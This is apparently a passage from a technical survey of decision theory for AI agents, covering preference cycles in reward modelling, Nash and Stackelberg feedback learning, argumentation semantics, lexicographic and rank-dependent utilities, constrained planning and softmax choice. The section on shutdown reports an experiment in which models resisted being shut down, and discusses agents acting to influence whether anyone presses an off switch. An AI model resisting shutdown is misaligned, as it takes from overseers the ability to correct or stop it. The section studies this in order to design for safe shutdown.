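A single score can't represent a cycle. According to a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the fitted scores instead rank responses by the average share of comparisons they win, given enough data. If the ten people compare every pair equally often, the averages are 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for C. The fitted scores predict that C beats B 53% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. A chatbot trained hard enough on these scores always answers C, though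 six of the ten people prefer B to C.

The scores also depend on which pairs the developers showed. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that leaving out one comparison in a cycle can decide the winner. In this example, A wins if nobody compares A with C, and B wins if nobody compares A with B.

Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. If the pool contains three copies of C, B's average rises to 0.55, because B usually beats C and now faces more copies of it, while each copy's average falls to 0.525. B now ranks above C, although nobody's preferences have changed. Exact copies don't affect the equilibrium lottery, except that they split C's probability of one quarter between them, but Halpern and colleagues warn that copies with tiny differences can change the lottery.

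### Nash and Stackelberg learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot towards the equilibrium lottery. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes two main steps:

1. Fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that people prefer the first. It gives no score to a response on its own, so it can represent cycles.
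2. Find the chatbot policy whose responses do best against the strongest competing policy, according to the preference model.

A policy here means the probabilities with which the chatbot gives each response. Write P(π, π′) for the probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from π′. The training looks for the π that maximises, against the worst π′,

P(π, π′) − τ·KL(π) + τ·KL(π′)

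KL measures how far a policy has moved from the original model, and τ is the size of the penalty for moving. For one prompt with a short list of responses and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. Chatbots have too many possible responses to compute the solution exactly, so developers approximate it by self-play, training the chatbot against responses from its own earlier versions.

Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee for this method. Suppose each annotator values responses between 0 and 1, and picks the better of two with a probability that rises with the difference in value times a constant β. When β is large, the best possible average value is at most about β/2 times the average value the maximal lottery achieves, and no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a better ratio. If a reward score is used instead, the ratio can be at least β, so the worst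 case is at least twice as bad.

Some users may dislike a chatbot that answers at random. Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader gives a response first and a Follower, having seen it, tries to improve on it. In the example, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. A beats the Follower's reply 30% of the time, while B and C each do so 40% of the time. The Leader therefore doesn't need to randomise and can always give B or always give C.

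The Follower also helps a user who wants to see alternatives. Someone who likes A best has a 58% chance of seeing it in three draws from the equilibrium lottery. With a Leader and two rounds of the Follower, that user sees all three responses.

Pásztor and colleagues tested these methods on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Judged by their preference model, the Nash-trained version beat one trained on reward scores 61% of the time. The Leader did no better than the Nash version, but the Follower beat it 59% of the time, though this required generating a second response. These comparisons mainly show that the training reached its target, because the same kind of preference model had guided the training. On an outside benchmark with a larger model, the Follower won 45% of comparisons and the Leader 35%, but the Follower satisfied fewer instructions that a program could check (62% against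 72%).

### Training that keeps circling

A preference cycle can also stop training from settling. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines that repeatedly collect comparisons of the current model's responses and train on them. If the model mostly answers A, the comparisons favour C, so the next version moves towards C. The comparisons then favour B, and then A again.

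They analyse a method called Identity Preference Optimization on a symmetric cycle, in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. The policy keeps oscillating around the equilibrium if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reference model (the one that training penalises the chatbot for moving away from) follows the latest version. The share of comparisons that use the current model's own responses is λ, and β sets how strongly each round responds to the comparisons. If every response beats the next 60% of the time and all comparisons come from the current model, oscillation requires β above about 17 with a fixed reference, above about 7.5 with α = 0.9, and above zero with α = 1. Developers can prevent the oscillation by keeping the reference closer to a fixed model, mixing in older responses or taking smaller steps.

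Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with preferences built from human ratings, and a related method, Direct Preference Optimization, behaved similarly. Their data contained 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They picked a random quality, such as helpfulness or verbosity, for each pairwise comparison, so these counts don't show how common cycles are in practice. In the transitive cases, the same aggressive settings caused a different problem, where the model gave almost only its top response.

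Self-play can have the same problem. In a common version, each new policy starts from the last one and competes only with its responses, which corresponds to α = 1 and λ = 1. Usually, only the average of all the policies is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium, and the last policy may not.

### Do models that allow cycles predict better?

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward score and adds a cyclic term. The model predicts the log-odds that people prefer one response to another as the difference between the two scores plus the cyclic term, which it computes from a short vector for each response. For the ten people, the scores would be about 0.15 for C, 0 for B and −0.15 for A. The cyclic term adds 0.55 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A, which outweighs the differences between the scores.

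On RewardBench 2, a test of whether a model picks the best of several responses, this raised accuracy from 55.9% to 57.6% with a small base model and from 70.1% to 71.0% with a larger one. The larger model's gain could be mostly noise, since removing parts of the new model sometimes raised accuracy by up to 0.6 points. The benchmark also doesn't specifically test cycles. The results were clearer on artificial data in which one response beat three others that formed a cycle. There, the hybrid model learned the pattern faster and more accurately than a purely cyclic one.

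Chatbots trained with the small hybrid model also improved, winning 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 40.9% with an ordinary reward model. But their training also emphasised the scores early on and introduced the cycles gradually. Huang and colleagues found that this schedule alone added 1.75 points on another benchmark. The evidence supports modelling cycles where annotators disagree, but doesn't establish that cycles account for most of the gain.

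### When a rejected option changes the choice

Adding an option can change an agent's choice even if the agent rejects the new option. In a study of shoppers, a cheaper brand of baked beans had 19% of sales. When the shop added a smaller can of the same brand at the same price, hardly anyone bought it, but the original can's share rose to 33%. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) retells the study and shows that automated reasoning can go wrong in a similar way.

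In abstract argumentation, a program lists arguments and records which ones attack which. A rule, called a semantics, determines which sets of arguments the program may accept. Accepting a set can be interpreted as preferring it to every other set the program could have accepted, including the empty one.

Their example starts with two arguments, a and b, where a attacks b. Nothing attacks a, so most rules accept {a}. Someone then adds an argument c that attacks a, while b attacks c. The attacks now form a loop, and many rules accept nothing. The agent has rejected c, and the relation between a and b is unchanged, but the agent now prefers the empty set to {a}. An adviser could use this to talk an agent out of a decision without offering any argument that the agent accepts.

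Kampik and Nieves call the missing property reference independence: if the choice from a longer list includes nothing new, it should be the same as the choice from the shorter list. Many rules allow several sets, so they use a weaker version as their test. For every set that a rule allowed before, it must afterwards allow either that same set or one with a new argument in it. Two of the rules they examine pass:

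- Naive semantics allows any set of arguments that don't attack each other, as long as no further argument would fit.
- CF2 semantics groups arguments that can reach each other along chains of attacks. It works through the groups in the direction of the attacks, applying the naive rule to what remains in each.

Once c is added, CF2 allows {a}, {b} or {c}, so the agent can keep {a}. But it has to remember its earlier choice, because CF2 also lets it switch to {b}. Naive semantics passes only because it ignores the direction of attacks, so it allowed {b} from the start, even though a attacks b and nothing yet attacked a.

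The other rules (complete, preferred, stable, semi-stable, grounded, ideal, eager, stage and stage2 semantics) fail. CF2 also fails if the agent accepts only arguments that belong to every allowed set, since {a}, {b} and {c} have no argument in common.

Kampik and Nieves prove that all the rules above, except stable semantics, which their theorem doesn't cover, pass the weak test if the new arguments leave the attacks between old ones unchanged, create no new loops and can't be reached from any existing loop. They admit that these restrictions are severe. An agent can't refuse to hear an objection just because it completes a loop, but it could treat the loop as a warning and look for more information before deciding.

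Failing the test seems worse for actions than for beliefs. If a is a belief and c is a new objection to it, suspending judgement is reasonable when the agent can't tell which of the three arguments to reject. If a is a plan to launch a product, accepting nothing means not launching, so the agent abandons the plan because of an objection it doesn't accept.

### Avoiding money pumps without consistent choices

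In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that an agent can have it while breaking all of these consistency conditions. An agent that refuses every trade is safe but misses good offers, so they also required "maximal opportunism", roughly that the agent takes the clear gains open to it. Even an agent that meets both requirements can violate all the standard consistency assumptions. They needed two further conditions to derive choices that follow a single ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence.

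Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than an option given up earlier also stops the basic pump after one trade. After trading A for C, the agent refuses B because it prefers A to B. But it also prefers B to C, so with cyclic preferences the policy sometimes requires the agent to act against a current preference.

### Computing costs and remaining consistency

For a short menu, finding the equilibrium lottery takes little computation. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that linear programming solves the game in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Filling in the table can take more work, because it needs a comparison for every pair of options instead of one utility for each option. A preference model that takes two responses together as input has the same problem, but the hybrid model of Huang and colleagues processes each response only once and then combines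 the results with simple arithmetic. In argumentation, an agent can check for loops in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks, and can build one CF2 set group by group without listing all the other CF2 sets.

An agent that chooses equilibrium lotteries has complete and continuous preferences, but they need not be transitive or satisfy independence. If it can choose any mixture of the options, no alternative beats its lottery more than half the time, and its choices are consistent from one menu to another. If it must choose a single option, a cycle may again leave it with no best choice. An agent that uses CF2 and remembers its earlier choices is consistent in a weaker sense, because it changes an earlier conclusion only when it accepts something new.

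## Relaxing independence and continuity

The independence and continuity axioms both concern probabilities. An agent that breaks one of them can still rank every pair of options without cycles, but its ranking no longer matches the expected value of any single utility function. Continuity is easier to give up, because the agent can still compare options by expected utility if it uses several utility functions in order of priority.

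### Utilities in order of priority

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that completeness, transitivity and independence are enough for a version of expected utility theory in which each outcome has a list of utilities. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if there are utility functions u₁ to u_d such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when

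EUₖ(X) > EUₖ(Y) at the first position k where the two lists of expected utilities differ

Economists call these utilities lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way. A list with only one entry gives ordinary expected utility. The booking agent with separate scores for schedule and budget also had several utility functions, but it had a preferential gap whenever they conflicted. Here the order of priority resolves every conflict, so the preferences are complete.

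Hausner's theorem doesn't specify the length of the list of utilities. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two utilities are enough under their Safety First axiom, the condition described earlier that no reward can make up for a risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe gets the utilities (−1, 0), and a safe outcome o gets (0, u(o)). The first expected utility of a lottery is then the negative of its probability of catastrophe, so the agent picks the safest option and uses u only to break ties.

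They extend this to agents that act many times, assuming that past events don't affect how the agent ranks possible futures. For a sequence that starts with an event e and continues with τ, the list of utilities is

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

Here r(e) is a list of rewards, one for each priority, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. All its entries above the diagonal are zero, so a lower priority never affects a higher one. With a single catastrophe, and for any event that doesn't end the sequence, the formula becomes

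u₁(e, then τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e, then τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)

where γ(e) is an ordinary discount factor. Suppose a robot earns 10 now, then runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and otherwise earns another 5. Without discounting, the utilities of what comes after the first reward are −0.1 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Those of the whole sequence are −0.1 and 0.9 × 10 + 4.5 = 13.5. The 10 counts as only 9 because a catastrophe would make everything the robot had already earned worthless.

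### The price of absolute priority

Under these preferences, a policy that is safe with probability 0.950 and earns 1 beats a policy that is safe with probability 0.949 and earns 1,000. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases where one goal can't be traded for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

In practice, the second number would hardly ever matter, because estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal. A designer who estimates safety by simulation needs about 380,000 runs of each policy for a true difference of 0.001 to equal two standard errors. With far fewer runs, the agent's choice of policy would depend largely on chance errors in the estimates, and the rewards would still have no effect.

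A large penalty can produce the same choice without giving up continuity. In this example, a penalty of more than 999,000 for a catastrophe is enough. But to set the penalty, the designer has to know in advance how much reward could be at stake and how small the differences in risk could be.

### A tolerance brings back cycles

The usual fix is to ignore differences in safety that fall within a small tolerance. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) includes such a tolerance in a model of how people such as doctors weigh competing goals. Apart from random errors, the choice between two options depends on the most important goal only if they differ on it by more than the tolerance. Otherwise, it depends on the next goal.

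Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the agent compares these policies in pairs:

| Policy | Probability of safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 1 |
| B | 0.942 | 10 |
| C | 0.934 | 100 |

The agent prefers B to A because B earns more and their safety differs by only 0.008. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But A is safer than C by 0.016, which is enough for the agent to prefer A to C, so its preferences form a cycle.

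The repair therefore breaks transitivity, which Hausner's theorem had kept. This needn't be a problem for Hüyük and colleagues, who want to describe people's choices and don't assume that those choices are transitive. It matters more to a designer, because an agent that replaces A with B and later B with C ends up with a level of risk that it would have refused if it had compared A with C directly.

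*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) measures the tolerance from the best available policy. If A, B and C are all available, the agent rules out C, which is more than 0.01 below A, and chooses B. This method always gives an answer, but removing A makes the agent switch from B to C, even though it wouldn't have chosen A. Its choices from pairs still form the cycle.

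The agent could avoid cycles with a fixed threshold, treating all policies with at least a 0.94 probability of safety as equally safe and ranking the rest by safety first. But this violates independence. Policies at 0.94 and 0.98 count as equally safe, so the agent chooses between them by reward. If each is mixed half and half with certain catastrophe, their probabilities of safety fall to 0.47 and 0.49, and the agent must choose the safer one even if the other has a higher reward.

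Tolerances also add up over time. An agent that accepts an extra 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 50 steps has a 39% chance of catastrophe by the end. To keep the total below 1%, it can accept only about 0.02% at each step. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same difficulty with an earlier algorithm. That algorithm provably finds the intended policy if the tolerances are small enough, but tolerances that small are generally too tight to express what users want.

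### Does a safe assistant need absolute priorities?

Instead of training agents to have preferential gaps, as Thornley plans, designers could give shutdown absolute priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, where "non-Archimedean" means that one utility can be infinitely larger than another. They want an assistant that never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered, never causes one its user hasn't ordered, and ranks its tasks the same way in either case.

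The last condition and the requirement that tasks don't affect the ranking of shutdown together imply that utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. The other two conditions require the shutdown part to depend on the user's instruction, so the agent gets a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but not for three. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the agent would no longer prefer good work to bad. A lexicographic utility, which ranks outcomes by obedience first and by the tasks second, solves both problems.

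The argument assumes no limit on what the tasks could be worth in total. If a designer can cap that total, a finite bonus above the cap also works, so "requires" in the title is too strong.

Absolute priority also works best when the agent is certain whether it is obeying. If it could make its off switch slightly more reliable, it would do so before any other work, however much effort that took. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for other rules. A robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But their model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover the case that most concerns Thornley, in which an agent gives something up now to influence whether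 anyone presses the button later.

Chatbots don't reliably follow even the priorities they are supposed to have. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers instructed models from 2025 to allow shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt should take priority.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

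Independence is harder to give up, because the agent can no longer simply average utilities. The economist John Quiggin proposed a replacement in 1982, now called rank-dependent utility. The agent sorts a lottery's outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ) and values the lottery at

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and determines how much a possible improvement counts. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

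Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, uses the example of someone choosing between a stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. But if r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

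so this person takes the stable job. Someone with r(p) = √p would value the start-up at 4.88 and take it.

Quiggin meant to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that it is rational to choose this way. On her view, utilities and probabilities don't determine how much an agent should care about a benefit it would get in only some cases. The agent has to decide that too, and weighting each benefit by its exact probability is only one option.

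*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that under this rule, as long as r is strictly increasing, improving any possible outcome makes a lottery better. The agent therefore never prefers a lottery to one that stochastically dominates it, meaning one that is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some. The paper also shows that an agent can put infinite weight on the worst outcome and still obey this principle, though such an agent also gives up continuity.

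### Assuming the worst probabilities

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can use a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. Like Bewley's agent, it has a set C of probability distributions. It values an option X by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

V(X) = min Σ p(s) u(X(s)), over all distributions p in C

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s. Bewley's agent keeps independence and gives up completeness, whereas the worst-case agent can rank any two options but breaks independence.

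Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how the worst-case agent violates independence. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If utility equals money, a $100 bet on black is worth 0 to the agent, because there may be no black balls, and a $100 bet on yellow is worth 0 for the same reason. Suppose each bet is then mixed half and half with the bet on yellow. Yellow mixed with yellow is still worth 0, but tossing a coin to decide between black and yellow gives a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth about $33. The agent is therefore indifferent between the original bets but prefers one mixture to the other.

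Mixing helps because the bets on black and yellow hedge each other. *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Miyashita and Nakamura, 2021) describes the weaker axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler used in place of independence. The weaker axiom applies only when the third option gives the same result in every state, because such an option can't hedge anything.

### Abandoning a plan

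A rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million makes the typical choices in Allais's two problems. It takes the sure $1 million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

We can split the first of these choices into two stages. The agent has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million, which ends the game. Otherwise it chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

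| Plan | Value at the start | Value on reaching the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.990 | 1.653 |

At the start, the agent plans to take the $1 million because that makes the whole game risk-free. By the time it reaches the choice, the 89% chance has been resolved, so its choice no longer affects the risk of the game as a whole. It now gambles because it values the gamble on its own more than the $1 million. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and pay a small amount at the start to commit itself to taking the $1 million.

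The worst-case agent can do the same thing with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a yellow ball pays $100 immediately. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, then bets on red or black and wins $100 if it is right. At the start, planning to bet on black is worth about $67, because black and yellow together make up two-thirds of the balls. Planning to bet on red is worth only about $33, because there may be no yellow balls. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, red has at least a one-third chance and black may have none, so the agent bets on red.

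These reversals can lead to a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, describes a decision tree in which a fair coin toss determines which of Allais's two choices the agent faces. In each choice, a trader charges a fee, say $1, for the option the agent prefers, so the agent pays however the coin lands. Before the toss, the agent's two preferred options together give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The two options it turns down give the same odds, so the agent pays $1 without improving its chances.

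### Hammond's argument and the replies

Peter Hammond's argument for independence starts from an agent that prefers A to B:

1. Suppose the agent has a chance p of getting to choose between A and B, and otherwise gets C. If it reaches the choice, only what it can still get should matter, so it chooses A.
2. Before the chance event, its behaviour therefore leads to a lottery with a chance p of A and otherwise C.
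3. Now suppose the agent has to choose at the start between this lottery and the same lottery with B in place of A. The possible results are the same as before, and Hammond holds that the timing of a decision shouldn't affect which results the agent picks. So it must choose the lottery with A, as independence requires.

The argument doesn't use continuity, so a lexicographic agent can satisfy every step. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a form of lexicographic utility from these conditions and some further ones.

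Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the first step. He argues that if an agent's preferences violate independence, the risks it has already run can still matter to it. In the two-stage game, an agent that reaches the choice should still count the 89% chance it had of winning $1 million. It then compares 1 with 0.990, as it did at the start, and takes the $1 million. This agent is dynamically consistent, but it has to remember what could have happened. Two agents with the same original preferences and the same remaining options may also choose differently because they faced different risks earlier.

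The philosopher Edward McClennen instead defended the resolute agent, which would keep to its plan to take the $1 million. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice is again weaker for software than for people.

Hill (2020) argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken. It compares plans and choices at the points where the modeller's decision tree branches, but the agent may have different possibilities in mind. Hill finds that the conflict between dynamic consistency and decision rules that violate independence disappears if the definition uses the agent's own possibilities.

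Hammond's argument shows that an agent can't violate independence while also always carrying out its best plan and ignoring what might have happened. Without Hill's change to the definition, a designer has to give up one of the three. Giving up the last may have few drawbacks for software with a reliable memory.

### Limits on average cost

Engineers often tell an agent to maximise its expected reward while keeping some expected cost below a limit. Such constrained decision problems break both independence and continuity. Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most 1 unit of damage on average:

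| Option | Reward | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 2 |
| Drive slowly | 2 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The robot prefers driving slowly to driving fast because driving fast exceeds the damage limit. But if a coin toss makes it wait half the time, driving fast in the other half causes 1 unit of damage on average, which is within the limit, and earns 5, while driving slowly earns 1. The robot then prefers driving fast, so mixing both options with waiting reverses its preference.

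The robot's best policy is to toss a coin itself, driving fast half the time and slowly the other half. It then earns 6 on average with exactly 1 unit of damage, three times what it could earn by always driving slowly. No fixed penalty for damage can make it strictly prefer this mixture. If each unit costs it less than 4, it should always drive fast, and if each costs more than 4, always slowly. At exactly 4 it is indifferent between all mixtures, including those that exceed the limit. (An entropy bonus, covered in the next section, also breaks independence by rewarding randomness.)

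Continuity fails at the limit. The half-and-half policy is better than driving slowly, which is better than always driving fast. But adding any chance of always driving fast to the half-and-half policy takes it over the limit and makes it worse than driving slowly, so no mixture of those two policies is exactly as good as driving slowly.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a similar example to test the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. They prove that this holds exactly when preferences satisfy the four standard axioms and one about how delay affects value. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many animal goals, such as finding food while keeping risk low enough to survive, do not meet these conditions.

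### Planning one step at a time

Dynamic programming, the standard way to plan over many steps, works backwards and keeps only the best continuation from each situation. This finds the best plan only if replacing a continuation with a better one always improves the whole plan, and independence guarantees that it does.

Working backwards also works for lexicographic agents, which compare short lists of numbers instead of the single numbers an ordinary agent compares. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in any finite problem where the agent discounts the future at every priority level, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting point. Their Safety First model doesn't discount catastrophes, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it, but working backwards still succeeds if the problem has a time limit. Discounting catastrophes would satisfy the theorem's condition, but the agent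 would then see some benefit in merely postponing one. With a time limit, a lexicographic agent keeps completeness, transitivity, independence and dynamic consistency.

A rank-dependent agent can value a single lottery by doing little more than sorting its outcomes. Planning a sequence of choices can be harder. Working backwards from the last choice finds only what a sophisticated agent will end up doing, which may not be the plan that looks best at the start. Finding the best initial plan can require comparing whole plans, and 20 two-way choices allow more than a million of them.

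An agent that cares about risk may also have to remember what it has earned. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses 0 or 1, with a penalty for the variance of its total. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first reward. Dynamic programming can work again if the description of each situation includes the total so far and the agent values final totals by an ordinary utility function. A variance penalty isn't such a function, so an agent with this penalty may need to compare whole plans even if it keeps track of its total.

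The worst-case agent must calculate one expected utility for each distribution in its set, or solve a minimisation problem if the set is infinite. Working backwards finds its best plan if the worst probabilities at each stage can occur together with any probabilities at the other stages, a condition the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003. In the two-stage urn game, the agent's set would have to include an urn with only red balls to meet this condition, although the agent knows that just a third are red. The agent would then plan from the start to bet on red, and would do so. The rank-dependent and worst-case agents both keep completeness and transitivity, and also continuity if r is continuous and the set of distributions is closed.

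Ordinary dynamic programming fails for constrained problems because whether an action is allowed depends on what happens in other branches. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the delivery robot has to drive or stays parked. Before the toss, a plan to drive fast causes 1 unit of damage on average, which is within the limit. If the robot then has to drive, the plan causes 2 units, which exceeds the limit, so a robot that re-plans at this point will drive fast only half the time. Linear programming can find the best randomized policy efficiently when the problem is small and fully known, but that policy may be wrong for a different starting point.

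## Choosing with noise and information costs

Most of the agents described so far choose the best option by their own standard, or one of several acceptable options, and never anything else. Real agents make mistakes, and make them more often when the options are close in value. The commonest model of such an agent in machine learning is the softmax rule, which gives each action a the probability

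P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)), summed over all actions b on the menu

Here u(a) is the value of action a, and β is the inverse temperature. An agent with β = 0 picks every action equally often, and as β grows, it gets closer to always picking the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula reward models use to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 2. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the agent picks the actions with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. It gets 0.788 on average.

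Many other formulas also make better actions more likely. Researchers have derived this one both from the cost of searching for a good action and from axioms about random choice. The two derivations give the same probabilities but assign very different values to the menu as a whole.

### Paying to depart from a default

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) starts with an agent that searches by drawing options at random. If each draw hits the target with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. The paper assumes that the cost of a search depends continuously on p, falls as p rises, and adds up when the agent narrows the search in stages. Hitting a target with probability 1/4 must then cost twice as much as hitting one with probability 1/2, because the agent can reach it by halving the options twice. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions,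 so the cost is −(1/β) log p for some constant β > 0.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had already derived a logarithmic law of this kind and interpreted it physically. Squeezing a gas particle into half its box makes its position less uncertain, and each further halving takes the same amount of work.

To apply this to choice, the modeller gives the agent a default policy Q, the probabilities with which it would act without thinking. Thinking changes Q into a new policy P, and the agent chooses the P that maximises

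Σ P(x)u(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the divergence of P from Q, the same measure that developers use to keep a chatbot close to its original model during training. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(βu(x))

and the choice as a whole is worth (1/β) log Z. If Q gives every action the same probability, P is the softmax rule.

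When β is very large, the information cost is close to zero, so the agent takes the best action and the choice is worth as much as that action. As β approaches 0, the information cost of departing from the default policy becomes too high, so the agent keeps that policy and the choice is worth the default's average, which is 0.5 in the example. With a negative β, the formula shifts probability towards the worst actions, which Ortega and Braun use to represent an opponent. At β = 2, the agent in the example gets 0.7876 on average, minus an information cost of 0.1331, so the choice is worth 0.6545.

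An agent can follow this policy without calculating any of the probabilities:

1. Draw an option x at random from the default policy.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β(u(x) − u*)), where u* is the highest utility available.
3. If it fails, draw again.

In the example, the agent always accepts the action worth 1, but accepts the one worth 0.5 only about 37% of the time and the worthless one about 14% of the time. It needs two draws on average. This procedure is close to Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option, except that the standard varies randomly from draw to draw.

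Ortega and colleagues simulated the procedure with one million policies, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, in random order. The number of policies the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to β, while the utility it obtained rose more and more slowly. According to the formulas, an agent with β = 10 inspects about 19 policies and gets a utility of 0.89 on average, and one with β = 100 inspects about 199 and gets 0.99. An agent would have to inspect all one million to be certain of finding the best policy.

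The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. If only one policy in the million were worth 1 and the rest were worthless, an agent would need about 500,000 draws on average to have an even chance of ending up with it. The agent also has to know u*. If it knew only that no utility is above 2, and used 2 in place of u* in the simulated problem with β = 10, it would need about 22,000 times as many draws.

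It's also doubtful that information cost measures computing time. Going from 19 draws to 199 takes about ten times as long, but the logarithm of the number of draws less than doubles. Ortega and colleagues say that the exact relationship between information cost and time or memory is unknown. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, treat the divergence as one of many possible costs, since different algorithms can need very different amounts of effort to remove the same uncertainty. For example, searching a sorted list by repeated halving takes far fewer steps than checking every entry. They find some evidence that the divergence is the part of the cost that no cleverer strategy can remove. On that reading, it is a lower limit on effort and doesn't predict how long a particular program will run.

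### Axioms for an agent that randomises

An agent that satisfies independence everywhere has no reason to use the softmax rule. It would value its own random choice in the example at the average, 0.788, and would do better by always taking the action worth 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves this by treating chance events and the agent's own choices differently. The axioms are:

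- Chance: the agent's preferences over plans that involve no randomness of its own satisfy the four standard axioms, including independence, and are dynamically consistent.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu.
- Value of an option: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
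- Monotonicity: a better action is more likely, and improving an action never makes the menu worse.

Some common choice rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an agent takes its favourite action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu. Between A and a worse action B, it picks A 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. If an action C that is better than both becomes available, the agent picks A and B equally often. A softmax agent's odds between A and B would stay the same.

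Pitis's theorem covers finite decision problems in which the agent discounts the future and there are at least three actions. It also assumes that the agent averages over chance events in the usual way when they lead to further choices. Under these conditions, the agent satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a positive β such that it follows the softmax rule and values each menu at

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βu(a)) = Σ P(a)u(a) + (1/β)H(P)

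where u(a) includes the discounted value of whatever menus the action leads to. H(P) is the entropy of the agent's choice, the same measure as the neutrality score of the DReST agents but with natural logarithms.

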